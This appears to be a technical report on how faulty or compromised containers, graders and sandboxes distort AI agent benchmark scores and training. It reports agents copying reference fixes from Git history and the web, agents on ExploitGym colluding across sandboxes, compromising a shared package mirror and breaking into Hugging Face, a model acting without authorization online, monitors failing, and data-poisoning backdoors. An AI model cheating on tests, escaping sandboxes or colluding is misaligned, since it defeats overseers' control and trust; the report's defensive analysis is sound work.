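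The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Anthropic gave containers up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this. It advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. It asks benchmark maintainers to specify, for each task, a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the container is killed, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

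### Answers left in the image

The leftover Git history in SWE-bench's images is the best-documented case of an answer being accessible to an agent. Epoch AI explains that the build script moved the code back to the right commit and removed the link to the online repository, but could leave some of the later history on the disk. More recent studies show how much such leaks can matter.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found the same fault in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the score of a model in training jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The engineers became suspicious because its results on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that the agent had been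 taking the reference solution from the project's later history.

They then found the fault in two more benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and a milder form of it in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not have the fault, but images built from its build files did. Someone who built the images themselves would therefore have run an easier test than someone who downloaded them.

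Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, put numbers on the problem for Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own model, Composer. Cursor ran two benchmarks in their standard set-up and again in a strict one, which removed the Git history until grading and blocked the network except for package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual included these:

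| Model and setting | Standard set-up | Strict set-up | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 combinations of model and setting in the standard set-up and last in the strict one. All 18 ran in the same environment but exploited it to very different degrees.

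The differences combine the effects of the Git history and the open network. Cursor had another AI model read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. It found that the agent had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of them and searched the Git history in 9%, so the history was probably the smaller source of leaked fixes. The auditing model classed 63% of the successful solutions as copied, but the score fell by only 14 points, which suggests that Opus 4.8 could have solved many of those tasks without looking. The strict set-up also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, and this may explain part of the drop. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer, but the results hardly favor the company, since Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

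SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their images and did more cleaning in early 2026. Cursor's copies predated the fix and still contained that history, much as images built on the backdoored Debian images still contained the backdoor.

An image can also give an agent a hint without containing the answer. One of the Multilingual tasks comes from a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The image included a prebuilt copy of jq made after the bug was fixed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with that copy, so it inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

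Scores can still be inaccurate after these leaks are closed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so even the strict scores reflect the benchmark's defects as well as coding ability.

### A compiler fault outside the container

A score also depends on the software that runs the model, which is usually outside the task's container. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in this software, one of them in a compiler, that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025.

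A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one at random from the more probable ones. Anthropic runs some of its models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, using a compiler called XLA to translate the code for them. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the ones the model could pick. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

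In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. This exposed another fault. The program used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and on TPUs this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips handle together). The fault could also depend on which operations had run before, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors. Reading the code would not have revealed the problem, just as reading the source code would not reveal Thompson's altered compiler, although here nobody intended any harm.

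Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected effects on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 too, but could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers do spot checks, and tries the change on a small group. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes one wrong token in a program may see an error message, correct the line and still pass the task. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The other two faults made diagnosis harder because each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

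The benchmarks missed a fault that users could see, so a steady score is weak evidence that the software behind a model has not changed. Outside evaluators are in a worse position than Anthropic was, because they reach the model over the internet and cannot inspect its servers. Another of the three faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour. Later requests in the same conversation were likely to go to the same wrong server, so in an agent evaluation the fault could have degraded a few tasks from beginning to end and left most unaffected. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and plans to run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

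### The head start in Zero Energy

A set-up error can also leave a score correct but change what it measures. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that an agent has to break into. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its purpose as testing whether a model can, without help, find and exploit a way in that nobody planted. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

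Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two infrastructure problems in this evaluation. A fault cut short the twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, and the institute reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs. A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, but it did not stop any run.

The institute disclosed the error and changed its description of the test. The models had no login credentials or internet access, but they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as though an attacker already had a foothold inside the network. In the next version of the range, the institute will run separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold.

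This correction affects some conclusions more than others. The results are good evidence that the two Astra models can take over a hardened network from a position inside it, but they do not show how often the models would have got in from outside. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models can probably do more than the range required. That is reasonable for an attack that starts with a foothold, but not for one from outside, where the head start may have made the models look more capable than they are. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected. If it had the same extra access, the access alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded.

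### Accidents as evidence about attacks

These cases show that a changed component can move a score by as much as the gaps between leading models, and that the run can still look normal. People found the faults because Poolside saw a sudden jump on a single benchmark, Anthropic's scores did not match a public leaderboard, and Anthropic's users complained. An attacker who changed a component deliberately could choose which model or tasks to affect, so an evaluator could not count on the shift canceling out in a comparison.

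The cases provide little evidence of how likely an attack is. None of them required stolen credentials or access to someone else's registry, and the people responsible had no stake in the result. They also don't show that an attacker could easily produce a chosen score. The same Git history and open network raised Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20.7 points and Opus 4.6's by less than 1 point, and either increase would have been hard to predict. The published cases are also unrepresentative, because they include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to write about.

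An evaluator cannot tell from a score alone whether a fault was deliberate. The 51 rejected Django solutions would lower the score by the same 2.2 points whether a maintainer made a mistake or an intruder changed the package on purpose. Evaluators could detect the shift in either case through control runs with known answers, but to find out who caused it, they need records of where the package came from and who changed it.

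## What a sandbox's containment depends on

Software mostly outside the image determines what an agent can reach from its container, while the image determines what it finds there. A record of where a package came from can help explain a wrong score, but is of little use for understanding what keeps the agent inside its sandbox.

### The parts that enforce the limits

| Component | What it does | What can happen if it is altered or set up wrongly |
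|---|---|---|
| Container runtime | starts the container and restricts which files, processes and devices it can use | the container gets a host folder or a privilege it should not have |
| Host kernel or hypervisor | the kernel serves every program on the machine, including those in containers; a hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart | a program gets out to the host, and perhaps into other sandboxes there |
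| Network rules | allow or block connections to other systems | the agent can reach the internet or an internal system |
| Package mirror | supplies packages to sandboxes that may not contact public registries | every sandbox that uses the mirror gets bad packages, or the mirror becomes a way out |
| Credential broker | keeps keys outside the sandbox and adds them to the agent's requests | a key goes to the wrong recipient |
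| Configuration | tells the other components which limits apply to which run | every component works correctly but applies the wrong limits |

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, combines most of these parts. According to Docker's documentation, each sandbox is a microVM (a small virtual machine), and a proxy outside it adds keys to the agent's requests, so the keys never enter the sandbox. Docker's list of settings shows that an organization can also send image downloads through its own mirror and other traffic through a company proxy. A project can keep its settings in an environment file and reuse them, so a mistake in the file affects every sandbox that starts from it.

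Two operators can start the same image, with the same digest, and one can have a sealed sandbox while the other has an open internet connection. Checking the image does not reveal this difference. Rebuilding an image also does not fix flaws in the host, so a container can be exposed even if its image is faultless. For example, in May 2026 Docker published advice on protecting containers from Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, on hosts that still ran an unpatched kernel.

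A sandbox can also fail to enforce the limits set in its configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a network restriction in Docker Sandboxes that lapsed after a restart. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a host folder that stayed writable even though the operator had attached it as read-only. In both cases, an operator who checked the settings would have found them correct.

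### One mirror for many runs

Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some tasks had no network access, while others needed a browser or had to install packages. The containers got packages from internal mirrors instead of the public registries, because OpenAI wanted to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the evaluation environment "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through the mirror.

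Runs in separate containers are not fully isolated from each other if both can contact the same service. Their isolation from each other then depends partly on that service, and if the service can also reach the internet, their isolation from the internet does too.

In July 2026, agents being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber capabilities, compromised a package mirror shared by OpenAI's training and evaluation workloads. Isolation between runs and isolation from the internet both failed. The agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

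### What the incident did to scores and training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents' efforts brought "no improvement on evaluation score". Even so, a correct answer from one of these runs is weak evidence that the agent could do the task. Most of the agents involved already had the expected answer through cheating, and OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they had found it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes an inquiry by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had been in contact, and that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark.

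Contact between runs also makes averages less reliable. In the Django example, averaging 25 independent runs reduced the standard error from 1.0 to 0.2 points. If the agents pass answers to one another, the scores of different runs will tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two runs, the standard error becomes

√((1 + 24 × 0.2) / 25) = 0.48 points,

which is about what four independent runs would give. An evaluator who did not know about the contact would still report 0.2. The formula covers only the random error, and a shared cheat would also push the average itself up.

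The benchmark's defects probably made the problem worse. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked on a task. Unsolvable tasks usually only lower a score, but here they also gave agents a reason to keep testing the sandbox.

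The effects on training are harder to measure. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal research model behind most of the activity. The model probed its infrastructure more often as training went on, particularly when tools were missing or broken, and was sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's behavior in July. It quarantined the model and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

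### The changes at OpenAI

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact, because virtual machines alone would not close a route through a service that every sandbox is allowed to use.

Two layers of network controls now restrict these workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system, but they can use a service that supplies cached web content when a task needs it. Other controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

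The second layer helps only if it does not fail together with the first. If each layer failed in 1% of runs for unrelated reasons, both would fail in 0.01%. But an agent that spends hours looking for weaknesses does not cause failures at random, and a single administrator account that controls both layers could disable both. The benefit is probably smaller than it would be if failures were independent, and it depends on keeping the two layers under separate control.

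OpenAI is also building automated tests that use its own models to check whether the isolation holds, and tools for stopping evaluations quickly. In late August, some research workloads were slowly resuming under the new controls, while others still needed upgrades.

### A kit that could change after approval

The credential broker in Docker Sandboxes had a different weakness. Users can add kits, which are bundles of tools and settings for an agent and may come from third parties. When a developer approves a kit's use of a key, the software records where the broker may send the key. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the broker did not enforce those destinations for third-party kits.

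Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, from the security company that found the flaw, explains that a kit the developer had approved once could send the developer's real key to an attacker. This required the developer to have already approved the service and then to start the altered kit. Docker rated the flaw medium severity, 5.6 out of 10. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that it affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. The log did not show that the broker had added a key to the request, so the connection looked legitimate.

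This was a failure of provenance. The developer had approved one version of the kit, and the software applied that approval to later versions without checking whether they matched the approved one. A moved tag creates the same problem for images. The virtual machine around the agent could have worked correctly throughout, because the key was never inside it.

Docker introduced the flaw in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. According to *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the new version enforces the approved destinations. It also treats approvals with no recorded destination, including old ones, as missing.

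The fix limits where keys can go, but an update may still change a kit's tools or instructions. Docker lets users pin a kit to an exact Git commit, so its contents stay the same, and lets organizations restrict where kits may come from. Docker's release notes from late 2026 also mention kit signing, though a signed update can still be harmful.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which its model Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. It identifies three incidents, involving six runs, in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but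 the machines had a live connection and Claude could reach the systems of real organizations. Anthropic attributes the live connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the misconfiguration.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found that its first count had missed a set of runs connected to the internet, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe. If each run had come with a tested record of its network access, Anthropic could have looked up which runs were online instead of inferring it from transcripts.

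Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006 in which a model got into real systems. Other runs may have had the same open connection without the model using it, so the count doesn't measure how often runs were misconfigured.

The false description also affects what the evaluations measured. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said that internet access was available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends stating limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment. Such an instruction still applies if someone mistakenly leaves a connection open, which would make a claim of no internet access false.

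Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and allow only a connection to the model. It also asks them to keep the keys for that connection outside the environment, verify the whole arrangement before every evaluation, and confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. When Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it found more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, so the problem was not limited to one supplier. None of these had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

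### Which checks would have helped

Checking a configuration can mean reading the settings or testing the running sandbox, for example by trying to open a connection that the rules should block. The two methods can produce different results, so the table lists them separately.

| Case | Verifying the image | Reading the settings | Testing the running sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | no | probably, if both companies had compared them with the prompt | yes |
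| Lapsed network rule and writable folder in Docker Sandboxes | no | no | yes, if the test covered a restart and the folder |
| Approved kit in Docker Sandboxes | only if the check also fixed the kit's contents | no | only if the test included a changed kit |
| OpenAI's package mirror | no | no | not with the tests OpenAI had used |

The clearest case is Anthropic's, where one attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have shown that the connection was open. Anthropic says that carefully validating all access paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A similar test of what the models could reach at the start might have exposed the unintended head start in Zero Energy.

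Checking the kit would have helped, though evaluators may not think of it as part of the image. Someone who pinned the agent's image by digest but fetched the kit by tag would still have been exposed. Fetching the kit by commit would have prevented later updates from changing it, even on a version of Docker Sandboxes with the flaw.

Verifying the image and configuration would not have stopped the incident at OpenAI. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in the package mirror. As far as the published account shows, the mirror was genuine software doing the job OpenAI had given it, so neither a check of its origin nor a hardware-signed report of the software on the machine would have revealed a problem. Evaluators can reduce this kind of risk by limiting what a shared service can do and reach, and by giving high-risk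 runs their own service.

Verifying a sandbox's configuration also helps little when the evaluator gives the model internet access on purpose. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The configuration was as intended, so stopping those actions would have required limits on what the model could do or someone watching the run.

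Monitoring can catch some of what these checks miss. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors for the behavior involved, so the estimate may be too optimistic about how they would perform in a new incident. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three original incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written that its environment was a simulation, as stated in the prompt, and the monitor treated this as true.

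## How faulty training environments affect the trained model

An evaluator who finds a broken image can repair it and rerun the evaluation. But if a developer has trained a model in that image, repairing it does not undo what the model learned there. Training on the results of the agent's attempts has already changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and every later copy of the model has those changes.

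### From an attempt to the weights

Reinforcement learning on agent tasks starts the same way as an evaluation. The agent attempts a task in a container, and tests check whether it succeeded. The result is then used as a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make what it did in successful attempts more likely and what it did in failed attempts less likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

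A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of its effect on the weights. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

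advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and two attempts truly pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If a fault in the environment marks one failure as a pass, the average rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

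| Attempts | Advantage in a sound environment | Advantage with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct attempts | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrongly accepted attempt | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the correct ones, and it reinforces the correct ones less than before. If the fault instead rejects one of the two correct attempts, that attempt's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the model learns to avoid a correct solution. If a missing library makes all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task and the computing time is wasted, but this can do less harm than training in a slightly faulty environment.

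### Random and systematic errors

One wrong reward among many thousands hardly matters, but errors are dangerous when they keep favoring the same behavior. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt was correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on what the agent did.

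Tests that sometimes fail because the machine is busy produce nearly random errors. Suppose such tests reject 20% of correct attempts and accept 10% of wrong ones. Correct attempts then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, a difference of 0.7 instead of the 1 that error-free tests would give. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model reached 72.0% on a math benchmark although the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance for these errors varies. If the training budget is fixed, slower learning also produces a worse model.

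The leftover Git history in some SWE-bench images is a systematic fault, because copying the developers' fix passes the tests every time and training would keep reinforcing the copying. Egashira and colleagues studied such faults by adding them to a grader for arithmetic problems with known answers. One faulty grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". Its error rate was very low at first because few answers contained the word, but the model learned to write what looked like a Python calculation with a made-up result. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, because the model could open with that word and still do the arithmetic. A grader that wrongly rejected a certain format only delayed learning, since the model switched to other formats.

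Not every systematic fault has such effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.2 points. The model had apparently not found a way to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. They conclude that the harm depends mostly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and short programs, and they found no training studies of graders for agentic tasks. An agent that can run commands for hours has more opportunities to find a fault, so the effects in agent training could be larger.

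### Environments made in bulk

Training requires far more tasks than evaluation, so researchers now generate environments automatically and share them across tasks. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) started with 128 Python projects, built one environment image for each and inserted bugs for an agent to fix. This produced 50,137 tasks, almost 400 per image. The image for pandas, a data-analysis library, is used for 2,277 of them.

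*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the cloud company Nebius, covers 20 programming languages. A language model wrote the build instructions for its base images, and an agent worked out how to install each project. *MindForge* (Chen, Chawa and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to choose a base image and another to write the Dockerfile and the test script. It produced about 1,700 usable tasks from roughly 3,900 pull requests.

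| | SWE-smith | SWE-rebench V2 | MindForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50,137 | 32,079 | about 1,700 |
| Who works out the installation | an agent, and a person checks it | an agent | two agents |
| Images | one per project | one per task, on shared base images for each language | one per task |
| Where the images are | one user's account on Docker Hub | Docker Hub | Harbor, a system for packaging and running agent tasks |
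| Main checks before release | more than 80% of the project's tests pass; each inserted bug breaks at least one test | at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it; three runs give the same results | the image builds from scratch; the test script fails before the fix and passes after it; a language model reviews the script |

The download command in SWE-bench's *SWE-smith Environment Assets* gives an image's name without a tag or digest. SWE-rebench V2 uses tags such as "316-f52f0bf", whose second half is the start of the project's commit hash, not part of a digest. It identifies the project's code but not the rest of the image, which could still change. Images can also disappear. *SWE rebench V2*, a copy of the dataset by other developers, leaves out three tasks because their images were no longer available on Docker Hub in July 2026.

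Several copies of a dataset can depend on one set of images. Harbor offers 111 SWE-rebench tasks from July 2026, and their images come from the same Docker Hub account as those of SWE-rebench V2. Images can also share package sources when they are built. Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* explains that the team building the first SWE-rebench, which has about 21,000 tasks, switched to internal mirrors after running into download limits at PyPI, Docker Hub and Ubuntu's package server. An altered package in one of those mirrors could have entered thousands of images.

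Checks before release catch random errors better than systematic ones. SWE-rebench V2 dropped 970 tasks because their results changed between runs, but a systematic fault gives the same result every time. Running the tests before and after the official fix checks only two versions of the code, so the tests may still accept many wrong patches.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for such patches in data that had already been used to train a model. The SWE-smith researchers had collected attempts that passed the environment's tests, mainly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. Rajan ran 873 of these accepted patches alongside the reference fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently from the reference in a case the task description covered. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results.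 A language model classified 6.9% of the patches as wrong fixes. A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first one's verdicts. Both models classified 6.4% of the patches as wrong, and at least one classified 10.5% as wrong. One patch removed security checks from a login service, and another contained a special case for the exact input the test used. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the rate of wrong fixes was 5.4%. No person labeled the patches, and Rajan did not measure what the trained model had learned from them.

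Developers may not notice the effects of a faulty training environment if later evaluations use the same software. *SWE Task Setup*, a guide to the AgentFly training framework, has users install SWE-bench's grading software for both training and evaluation. Users must also supply a folder of images for each, and the only requirement is that the folder contain the right files. A fault in the grading software could reward a bad habit during training and then count it as a success in the evaluation.

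### Poisoned environments

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt an agent through the environment where a developer collects its training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then train a smaller "student" model on the records. The simulated attacker controlled only some of the web pages or tool outputs that the teacher saw, and had no access to the records or the training program. Planted material led the teacher to leak user data during some tasks, and the records of those tasks went into the student's training data.

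The researchers used two benchmarks, τ-Bench for customer-service tasks and WebArena for tasks on websites. They then measured how often the student leaked data when it encountered the same planted material.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 200 of about 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Leaks before training | 17% | 41% |
| Leaks after training | 100% | 92% |
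| Task success before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The planted material already worked on some student models before training, but training made them far more vulnerable to it. Their task performance also improved greatly, so a developer who looked only at task success would have judged the training a success.

Four models designed to flag unsafe content did not reliably detect the poisoned records. The best one on the WebArena data found 69% of them without false alarms. On τ-Bench, the best one found 21% and flagged half of the clean records. Removing only some of the poisoned records may not prevent leaks. In a related experiment, the researchers put poisoned records directly into the τ-Bench training data, and 40 records had no effect but 100 led to leaks in 97% of tasks.

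Further training on clean data did not remove the behavior either. Boisvert and colleagues took models whose training data was 25% or 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The models still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks. In another test, they took a model whose training data was 5% poisoned and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate stayed at almost 100%. The planted material never appeared in the 200 training tasks, so the model never leaked data during training and there was nothing to correct. Even if it had leaked data, the reward would not have penalized it, because the reward measured only whether the model completed the task.

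No one appears to have independently replicated the environment experiment as of December 2026, and the trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have. Later papers study related attacks. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen a hidden behavior in a model that seems harmless beforehand, whereas it left the behavior unchanged in the GRPO test. The attack requires a training environment with outbound network access, so blocking that access would prevent it. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) considers agents that act safely when released but become harmful after a user fine-tunes them on ordinary data. Testing such an agent only before fine-tuning would miss the problem.

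### Recovering from a faulty environment

A developer who learns that an image was faulty first has to find out which attempts ran in it. The training program therefore has to store the image's digest for every attempt, along with the training step that used the attempt. The task's name is not enough, because a tag may have moved during training and the same task may have run in two different images. Nebius keeps each attempt's actions, patch, logs and test results, but its description does not mention image digests. Services outside the image need their own records. For example, OpenAI's training and evaluation runs shared a package mirror, and an image digest would not show which packages the mirror supplied during an attempt.

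With such records, the developer can roll back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before the first affected attempt. This removes the fault's influence but also discards everything the model has learned since. It works best when the fault arrived late in training. Suppose the pandas image in SWE-smith was faulty from the start, and each training step uses 64 randomly chosen tasks with eight attempts each. About 4.5% of all tasks use that image, so the chance that a step includes at least one of them is

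1 − (1 − 0.045)^64 ≈ 0.95.

The faulty image would very probably affect the first step, so rolling back would mean starting over. After 500 steps, about 11,600 of the 256,000 attempts would have run in the faulty image.

Retraining without the affected attempts is simpler when a student model has learned from a teacher model's records than when a model has learned by reinforcement learning. The student did not influence the teacher's records, so the developer can delete the bad ones and train again from the original model. In reinforcement learning, earlier attempts change the model that makes later ones. If the developer only deleted the affected attempts from the log, the fault would still have influenced later attempts, so the model has to make new ones from a sound checkpoint in a repaired environment.

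Repairing the environment and continuing training would be cheaper, but the model may keep the behavior it learned. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues also alternated between the faulty grader and an accurate one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the accurate grader every second step prevented the collapse, but the model still produced the word that the faulty grader rewarded.

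The developer can also test whether the fault affected the model by comparing checkpoints from before and after it. The test environment has to let the model show the suspected habit. If the fault was a leftover Git history, the developer could leave that history in a test image and count how often each checkpoint looks up the fix. Without the history, both checkpoints might behave the same.

This may be enough for an accidental fault that the developer understands and that affected few attempts. It is much weaker against a deliberate change, because the developer may not know what triggers the hidden behavior. Rolling back or retraining is then the safer choice, even at a high cost. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that hashes and attestations are not enough on their own. After a breach at a supplier such as Mercor, though, a developer might not know which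 environments had changed unless it had recorded their digests on delivery and could compare them with those of copies known to be sound.

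## Pinned inputs and reproducible builds

A developer that has recorded the digests of its environments can find out after a breach which ones changed. Digests can also keep changed components out. When an evaluator pins an image by requesting it by digest, Docker checks the image it receives and rejects it with an error if the contents differ.

### Pinning images and packages

To pin an image, an evaluator adds its digest to the name used for the download. The name can still include a tag, which the registry then ignores, according to *inspecting containers*, a guide from Chainguard, a company that publishes container images. The tag can stay as a note of the version. An image for several processor types has one digest for the whole set and one for each type, and a pin to a single type's digest works only on that type of machine. People who had pinned Trivy's image by digest before the attack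 in March 2026 would have kept receiving the clean image while the attackers moved the "latest" tag.

The packages that a build installs on top of the base image must also be pinned. SWE-bench's script for django-13371 requires asgiref 3.3.2 or later, so the installed version depends on the day of the build. A lock file lists one exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and often a hash of each file. If a mirror delivers a different file under the right version number, the hash does not match and the installation stops.

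A build can pin its system packages by date instead of listing each version. Debian keeps a public archive of earlier states of its package servers. A build that installs from the archive as of September 4, 2023, gets the same versions whenever it runs, as long as the archive stays online.

Some software for running agents now pins its sandbox by default. NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* describes NemoClaw, which names its sandbox image by digest in a bundle of settings called a blueprint. NemoClaw verifies the blueprint's digest at every launch, and an automated test rejects any change to the project that would bring back a movable tag. NVIDIA's claim that this makes silent replacement impossible is right for changes at the registry, but someone able to publish a new blueprint could still pin a different image.

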